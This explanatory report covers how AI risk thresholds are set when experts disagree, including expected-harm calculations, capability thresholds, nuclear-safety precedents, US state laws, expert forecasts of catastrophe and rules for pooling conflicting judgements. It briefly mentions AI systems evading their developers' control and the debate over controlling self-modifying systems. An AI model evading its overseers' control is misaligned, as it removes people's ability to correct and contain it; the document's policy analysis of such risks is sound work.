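# Setting AI risk thresholds when experts disagree about the danger

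## What is a risk threshold, and where does expert judgement enter?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that oversee them, have to decide at what point a model needs stronger safeguards and at what point it is too dangerous to release. They are concerned with rare but large harms, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack shutting down a power grid, or a system escaping its developer's control. There is no long record of past cases to show how often these happen, so companies and governments rely on expert judgement. The experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

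A risk threshold is a line drawn before a model exists. A model that crosses it triggers a response, which might be more testing, tighter security, a delay or a refusal to release. People define these lines in terms of quite different things, and using one word for all of them causes much confusion.

### Risk thresholds and expected harm

A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and harm above which a risk is unacceptable. Other industries have had numerical thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable"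 below one in a million. Between those figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

To compare a danger with a line like that, one has to put a figure on it. The usual figure is expected harm: the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over the outcomes. Where the harm comes from people who are trying to cause it, a convenient form is

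expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that criminals attempt one kind of ransomware attack on hospitals 200 times a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is 200 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $10 million a year. A new model then helps the criminals find their way through a hospital's network, and 3% of attempts succeed. Expected harm rises to $30 million a year, of which the model contributes $20 million. If a regulator has ruled that no single model may add more than $15 million a year, this model exceeds the limit. If the model also draws in enough newcomers to double the number of attempts, total expected harm reaches $60 million, because the factors multiply.

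Suppose one expert thinks the model would raise the success rate from 1% to 1.1% and another thinks it would raise it to 11%, but they agree on every other figure in the calculation. The added harm is then $1 million a year by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. The regulator's threshold lies between the two, so the experts disagree about whether the model exceeds it.

A known weakness of expected harm as a measure is that it equates a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths with ten certain deaths, which many people don't consider equally bad. Regulators who limit fatalities therefore tend to set a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, with lower frequencies for higher tolls.

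### From a level of harm to something testers can detect

Nobody can run a test on a model and read off dollars of damage per year. Testers can find out whether the model is able to do certain things, such as break into a practice network or correct a mistake in a laboratory protocol. Companies therefore work mostly with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers stronger safeguards, and it stands in for a level of risk. (The amount of computation that went into training a model is easier still to measure, but it is a much cruder stand-in. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.)

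Translating a risk threshold into a level of ability requires a risk model, which maps the steps that could lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues describe stating the risk threshold, mapping the pathways from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and then looking for the ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. In the hospital example, the calculation starts from a cap of $15 million in added harm, which allows the success rate to rise from 1% to 2.5%. Somebody then has to work out what a model would need to be able to do for criminals to succeed 2.5% of the time, and find test tasks that a model with that ability passes and a weaker one fails.

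That calculation depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they already have. A model that recites a textbook to someone who owns it gives no uplift. It can be hard to decide which resources count as ones people already have. Koessler and colleagues point out that the baseline could exclude today's AI systems, include only those of the company's competitors, or also include the company's own earlier models. This choice can determine whether a model passes. If a new model passes whenever it is only a little more dangerous than the last one, every model can pass while the total risk keeps rising. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still use inconsistent baselines, so one company's "small increase in risk" may not mean the same as another's.

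### Why the risk threshold does not decide on its own

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the better tool in principle, since they directly address the harm people care about. They nonetheless recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

Their main reason is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, and researchers don't understand well how these systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Results from model tests are much less uncertain. A strict rule would also give a company a motive to produce low estimates, which is easy to do when the estimates leave so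 much room for judgement.

Risk thresholds are useful because capability thresholds that nobody has tied to a level of risk may allow quite different levels of risk for different dangers. A company could unintentionally be strict about persuasion and lax about cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Naming an acceptable level of risk beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is fine.

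That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the same proposal says the risk threshold should only inform decisions. If a company may disregard a risk estimate when it has "good reasons" to distrust it, the company can still justify a release that exceeds the threshold. As a partial remedy, crossing the threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

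Other specialists support the general idea but are less supportive of this particular use of it. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people, most of them from an expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and 166 took part.

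| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be red lines (abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards) | 1.01 |
| There should be thresholds based on training computation | 0.28 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
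| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

The respondents were lukewarm about the use that Koessler and colleagues put first, and much more in favour of letting risk estimates directly influence release decisions. On average, they were neutral about a strict rule. Respondents from private companies were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else was moderately in favour (0.70). The survey is suggestive at best, because only 116 people finished it and its wording somewhat presupposed that thresholds are a good idea. Jonas Schuett is also an author of both works, so they are not fully independent.

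### A numerical threshold: damage to a reactor core

American nuclear regulation gives a numerical example of the whole chain. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two public health objectives. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. These are risk thresholds of a kind, but they are hard to apply to a pump or a valve. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes how the commission and its advisers developed levels of simpler measures beneath them. The lowest-level measure is the frequency of severe damage to the reactor core, which should stay below 1 in 10,000 per year of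 operation. Core damage serves as a proxy for deaths among the public, much as a model's ability does for harm from AI.

For most of its history, the core-damage figure has been a benchmark rather than a limit, though people often call it a limit. In 1990 the commission called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" and declined to make it a licensing requirement because the risk estimates were still too uncertain. William Travers, the NRC's chief of staff operations, wrote in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) that safety goals "are not limits, but something to strive to attain". He also noted that, for most plants, the core-damage figure could be stricter than the health objectives it served, which shows that a proxy can diverge from its objective even in a field with decades of engineering data.

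In July 2026, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed a draft rule that would turn the benchmark into a requirement. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), certain changes to a plant would have to leave the total frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year and add less than 5 in 10 million to it. The committee explains that risk assessment has matured. Koessler and colleagues hope AI will follow the same path, with risk estimates given more weight as they improve. In the nuclear case, it has taken 36 years to get from benchmark to proposed rule.

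### A legal definition without a probability

Two US state laws, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

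The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This sets a fairly demanding baseline for uplift, because a developer can treat information in a library as already available, but not information that only a rival's chatbot provides.

Both state laws specify the harm but not its probability, so they supply only part of a risk threshold. "Foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and the developers themselves define the capability thresholds that are supposed to correspond to it.

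Even the size of the harm is a choice. An earlier version of the New York act set "critical harm" at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment that lowered this number brought New York's law closer to California's. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" starts at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults the company for not explicitly linking this definition to its capability thresholds.

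### Where judgement enters

A virologist who calls a model too dangerous to release is interpreting the test results, estimating the probability of harm, and judging how much risk is too much. Two virologists could agree on the first two and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how much risk to accept.

Interpreting the test results means judging what they imply about harm in the world. A model might help beginners through a laboratory exercise yet make little difference to a terrorist group whose main difficulty is getting materials or keeping the work secret. Knowing which step holds attackers back requires subject expertise, and people without it have little to contribute, but the experts' own knowledge is patchy. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that existing model tests are too limited (1.21) and that specialists lack shared accounts of how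 the harm would come about (1.06).

The probability of the harm depends on the model, but also on how many people want to cause it, how competent they are, and how well hospitals or health agencies would respond. Experts have special authority here too, but because the events are so rare, it rests on their understanding of the mechanism and hardly at all on a record of correct predictions. Koessler and colleagues mention that the probability can be made easier to estimate by asking different assessors about different stages of a biological attack, from the idea through acquiring the agent to its release. This also means no single assessor can easily sway the overall estimate.

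How much risk is acceptable is a different sort of question, and expertise in virology or machine learning gives nobody a special claim to answer it. The answer depends on how to weigh lives against benefits, how much to spend on reducing a danger, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Nourbakhsh calls setting reactor safety criteria a "predominantly social and political task", and Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the criteria for AI. Answers vary widely even for familiar technologies. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries, a 100,000-fold range that is wider than many of the disputes about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The experts in the survey did not claim the job for themselves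 either. They strongly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43), mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42), and favoured panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

In practice, value judgements also affect the technical work. An analyst might count only harm within twelve months of a model's release, a period that suits a company's business cycle. This excludes harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to build. The cutoff makes the model look safer before any expert has estimated a probability, though the analyst may well think of it as a modelling convention.

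## How far apart are the experts, and over what?

The fullest measurements of how much experts disagree come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey the Forecasting Research Institute has run about once a month since June 2025. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

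Each survey has five or six questions, with written rules for deciding later which answers were right. The experts give numbers and explain their reasons, and the institute pays them for taking part and awards prizes for accuracy. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI catastrophe, are overrepresented on the panel, making up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered, while staff of the leading AI labs fell from 18% of those invited to 8% of those who answered. The institute reweights the answers to correct for this and finds that its main results barely change. Reweighting can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as whether an expert thinks forecasts of this kind are worth making.

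### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each one

When a question concerns a quantity, each expert gives a central estimate and a range. For example, experts estimated what share of American work hours people would do with the help of generative AI in 2030. The median central estimate was 18%, but the experts disagreed a good deal. A quarter of them gave 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. Individual experts were also unsure of their own estimates. The typical expert saw a one-in-four chance that the share would be 9% or lower and a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 28%.

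Murphy and colleagues separate the two by fitting a probability curve to each expert's answers, averaging the curves, and splitting the variance of the result:

total variance = average variance within each expert's curve + variance between the experts' means

Across all questions of this type, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. If the experts all had the same central estimates, about half the variance would remain.

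That result covers quantities such as work hours and drug sales. It doesn't apply to the chance of a catastrophe, because an expert's single probability for a single event already reflects all of their doubt.

### The forecasts of catastrophe

The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume something else has happened, in this case slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

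| Catastrophe occurs by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when no scenario was specified.

The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters saw a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The death threshold is close to the one in the California and New York laws, but the damage threshold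 is a hundred times theirs. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

A median is a poor measure of how far apart individuals are. The institute contrasts its panel's 2% with the 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades that it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Both men give a higher probability than the panel did, even though they are describing a worse event. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people chosen because they disagreed, and the two camps' median estimates were 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of about 170.

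### What the disagreements are about

Some of the gap comes from definitions. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers. One such study of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's 0.3% for the same year refers to about 800 million deaths. Deaths may also be the wrong thing to count. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left most people alive, many worried experts would call that a catastrophe, but it wouldn't count under LEAP's question.

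Experts also disagree about what AI can do now. In LEAP's slow scenario for 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In 2025, some respondents thought this scenario had already come true. One critic of the survey put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000.

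Experts who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about how much harm it will cause. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert in LEAP expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Experts with high forecasts argued that AI favours attackers because defenders are stuck with old systems and fallible staff. Another expert could accept every test result and still predict much smaller losses, because they think defenders will use the same models to fix their software before attackers can exploit it.

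Experts also disagree about how society will respond. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that any AI disaster would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make governments less likely to step in.

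Experts disagree more deeply about the long-run future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, compare podcast interviews with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects machine intelligence to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace, and thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and argues that nobody can guarantee control of them forever, and that a single failure might leave no chance to recover. Experts are also very uncertain about when highly capable AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AI can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100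 and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

People who accept all the same forecasts can still disagree because their values differ. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Over fifty years, that difference would come to more than 55 million lives. Rapid progress also goes with an extra 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk by 2100, and 8% of 800 million deaths, the smallest toll that counts as a catastrophe, is 64 million. The comparison is very rough, since it uses that minimum toll and ignores every other benefit of rapid progress. On these figures, the expected numbers of lives saved and lost are close, so the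 choice depends on whether a small chance of an enormous disaster is worse than a steady toll of the same average size, and on how much weight to give to people not yet born.

### How much of the dispute is about values?

The experts are closer together than one might expect, at least on human extinction. Koçak and colleagues analysed Lex Fridman podcast interviews from 2018 to March 2026. They had language models break each guest's argument into five types of premise: definitions, facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs the conclusions contradicted each other, and the models looked for the premises on which the two arguments disagreed. The researchers call a disagreement a "root" if it doesn't depend on another disagreement in the same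 pair.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for most of the remaining disagreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues summarise the wider dispute as design versus emergence, or whether AI is an artefact that its makers can predict and control or a process that will develop in ways they cannot foresee.

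The models were told to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, and they marked 42.5% of the evaluative premises as implicit, so the analysis was not limited to values that speakers stated openly. The same method found that values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, which suggests it can detect them, but that sample was small and the difference could be due to chance. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were later sorted into types.

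Even if the finding is right, values may still matter a great deal for thresholds. A podcast guest can stop at saying that extinction would be terrible, but a regulator also has to decide how much risk of it to accept.

### When the wording makes the disagreement

Survey questions can create or hide differences of opinion. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds of "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. That gap is far larger than the gap between the two camps in the institute's project.

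In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert on the LEAP panel saw a "23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. The questionnaire had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of progress. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability.

Experts' forecasts of the panel's vote can be a poor guide to how much they disagree about AI. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be hard to classify and expects half the panel to vote "rapid". Another thinks there is an even chance of progress so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Both answer 50%, so the survey hides a large disagreement. Two experts can also give different answers when they agree about AI. Suppose each puts the chance of rapid progress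 at 20%. One trusts the panel to judge correctly and answers 20%. The other expects everyone to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a quarter of the panel to do so even if it isn't. That expert answers 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25%, or 40%, because the two disagree about how accurately the panel will judge progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and announcement, which now give 23% as the share of panellists who "will say" that progress is rapid. It defended the question itself, arguing that anyone can count votes, whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". That is a fair reason, but at least one respondent admitted misreading the question, and there is no way to tell how many others did. The problem affected one question out of 18, and the later catastrophe questions asked directly for probabilities.

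### What evidence could settle soon

Disputes about present capabilities can end within months. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert forecast was that, by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These results are useful evidence about who understands the pace of progress, but they don't show who is right about the danger.

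Experts can resolve their differences over definitions without new evidence, by agreeing to use the same ones. A year or two of controlled trials and crime figures could narrow the range of their estimates of how capability leads to common harms such as fraud, but much less so for attacks that have never happened. Evidence of society's response will arrive gradually and won't always settle a forecast. For example, two days after the ninth survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as a restriction under LEAP's rules because the models had already been released.

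No test in the next two years can show whether people will keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Scientific agreement on such questions can take generations. Cotra (2026) points out in *Science and speculation* that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a consensus emerged. Better forecasts can show people what they are choosing between, but people will still have to choose according to their values.

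A single probability, often called P(doom), combines all of this. Suppose, for simplicity, that only rapid progress can lead to catastrophe. One expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe. Another is certain of rapid progress and thinks it would bring a 2% chance. Both report a P(doom) of 2%. If progress turns out to be rapid, the first expert's estimate rises to 10% and the second's stays at 2%. A company that had taken their matching numbers for agreement would then get opposite advice from them, just as its models became dangerous enough for the advice to matter.

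## How should conflicting judgements be combined?

A regulator who asks ten experts for the probability of a catastrophe gets ten answers, but needs a single number to compare with a risk threshold. The regulator could average the answers, follow whichever expert seems most reliable, or ask the experts to keep talking until they agree. A well-known theorem implies that talking until they agree should work, though it sounds naive on a subject like AI risk.

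### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing their own evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The two people only have to exchange their posteriors, not their evidence.

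Suppose two testers both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model can plan a cyberattack. Each runs a separate test that comes out positive 90% of the time if the model has the ability and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The odds that the model has the ability are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't, so both testers start at odds of 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and a negative result divides them by 9. The first tester gets a positive result and moves to 50%, while the second gets a negative one and moves to about 1%. They then tell each other these new probabilities but not their results. Each can work out the other's result from the new probability. The two results cancel out, so both testers go back to 10%.

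The agreed answer doesn't have to lie between the two starting answers. If both tests had been positive, both testers would have said 50%. After sharing their answers, they should both move to 90%, because each now knows of two positive results.

In a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that an opinion summarizes everything its holder knows, well enough that exchanging opinions can remove any disagreement that comes from having different information. They also acknowledge that Aumann's theorem depends on many strong assumptions. The one that matters most for AI is that people share a common prior. Two experts on opposite sides of the design-versus-emergence dispute can read the same test reports and remain as far apart as before. Many AI experts have known one another's views for years and still disagree. Aumann's theorem implies that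 they started from different priors, that they aren't updating as the theorem requires, or that at least one of them doubts that the other is, and more discussion may not fix any of these problems.

### Splitting the difference or standing firm

Philosophers have studied the same problem without assuming shared priors. They ask what someone should do when an epistemic peer, a person who has the same evidence and is about as good at judging it, disagrees with them. In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably use the $43 answer as proof that the second made a mistake, because they disagree about whether that answer is right.

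In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, which holds that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Elga argues that anyone who rejects this view could absurdly come to think of themselves as the better judge just by noting their past disagreements with a peer and assuming that the peer made most of the mistakes.

In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. If one peer has read that evidence correctly and the other has misread it, the view requires both to move equally far. Two people with unreasonable beliefs could also make those beliefs reasonable just by averaging them. Kelly thinks the right response depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees, so the person who read the evidence correctly may not need to move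 as far. Philosophers call a view steadfast if it allows people to keep their opinion when a peer disagrees.

The problem with standing firm is that someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as someone who has read it correctly. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* raises the worry that people who stand firm often end up claiming some private insight or treating everyone else as systematically misled, and then no longer regard the others as peers. But the equal weight view also has a problem. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it. The view has had a mostly hostile reception, though *More hope for conciliationism* argues that something like it probably follows if evidence of one's own fallibility should affect one's beliefs about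 the subject at all.

Both views are easier to apply to a restaurant bill than to AI. Elga allows that people who disagree about many connected questions may not regard one another as peers. AI experts are often in that position, since someone who thinks a colleague is wrong about the pace of progress, the value of current tests and the competence of governments has little reason to trust that colleague's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A regulator is better placed to be even-handed because they have no estimate of their own to defend. But Elga also extends the view to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself, so the regulator still has to find out which experts are better judges and give them more weight.

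### How an outsider can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who can't judge the subject directly can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts make, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

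Arguments are of limited help because a layperson cannot check most of what an expert relies on. The layperson can still notice when one expert answers every point the other raises, while the other leaves points unanswered. Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs because a trained debater can have both without knowing the subject.

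Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of papers with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In AI, a regulator will often find an interest on each side. Staff who own shares in a company gain if its next model comes out on time, and some safety researchers depend on funders who already believe the danger is serious. Goldman thinks interests are grounds for choosing between two experts only when one is clearly more compromised, and adds that a bias across a whole field is much harder for an outsider to spot.

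Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can often check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because some questions are hard only until a certain date. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such questions right has shown some knowledge. Forecasts about what AI can do can be checked this way every few months, but a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity can't be checked until it is too late to help.

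Some philosophers doubt that any of this helps a layperson much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) criticizes Goldman's way of framing the question. But a regulator can't abandon the problem, and will probably fall back on counting how many experts are on each side.

### Why ten experts may not be ten witnesses

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show what is wrong with simply counting. Let H be the claim that a model is dangerous, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe H. Their agreement should multiply a listener's odds on H by

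[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

The second bracket is what Y adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in it are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, Y adds nothing if Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

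Agreement among experts should move a listener much further if they reached their opinions independently. Suppose a listener starts with a 0.1% probability that a model is dangerous, and each expert is three times as likely to call a model dangerous when it is dangerous as when it is safe. If ten experts independently call the model dangerous, the listener should multiply the odds by 3 ten times, a factor of about 59,000, and end up at 98%. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the listener should multiply the odds by 3 once and end up at 0.3%.

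Real experts fall somewhere in between. They do think for themselves, but they have read the same company test reports and the same widely shared forecasts. Statisticians have a rough formula for what a partly overlapping panel is worth. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

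independent experts. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8. Adding more experts of the same sort hardly helps, because at that correlation even a panel of thousands is worth less than two independent people.

Nobody knows how strongly AI experts' judgements are correlated. The LEAP experts with ties to effective altruism may well share sources for their high estimates, and economists who give low estimates may have drawn on the same economic history. CCSP 5.2, a 2009 report for the US government's Climate Change Science Program by the engineer Granger Morgan, the physicist David Keith and others, describes the same difficulty among climate scientists. Experts know much of the same research but disagree about how far to trust it, even after discussing it, so it is hard to measure how much their opinions depend on one another.

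Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can sometimes add evidence. If nine competent virologists each looked for the best authority on a question and all chose the same colleague, their choice would be evidence that the colleague is good, even though none of them studied the question further. That would justify trusting the colleague more, but it would still be a mistake to treat the ten as separate investigations.

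### Three pooling rules

Suppose the regulator has no good reason to prefer any of the experts and decides to treat them equally. Weatherson describes the equal weight view as moving halfway towards the peer's probability, but halfway can be calculated in more than one way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project, the two camps' medians were 20% and 0.12%. Halfway between these probabilities is about 10%. If the regulator instead converts them to odds and takes the point that is the same factor away from both, the result is 1.7%.

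These are two different pooling rules, that is, formulas that turn several probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean of n experts' probabilities is

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

For the geometric mean of odds, each probability p becomes odds of p ÷ (1 − p). The rule multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

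pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the average of the middle two if the number of experts is even.

Suppose two experts on a panel of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other eight put it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 2.08%, the geometric mean of odds is 0.26%, and the median is 0.1%. With a risk threshold of 1%, the model fails under the arithmetic mean and passes under the other two, so the same estimates can lead to either result depending on which formula the regulator chooses.

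The rules also react differently when one person's answer changes:

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts say 10%, eight say 0.1% | 2.08% | 0.26% | 0.1% |
| One of the two says 90% instead | 10.08% | 0.40% | 0.1% |
| One of the eight says one in a billion instead | 2.07% | 0.06% | 0.1% |

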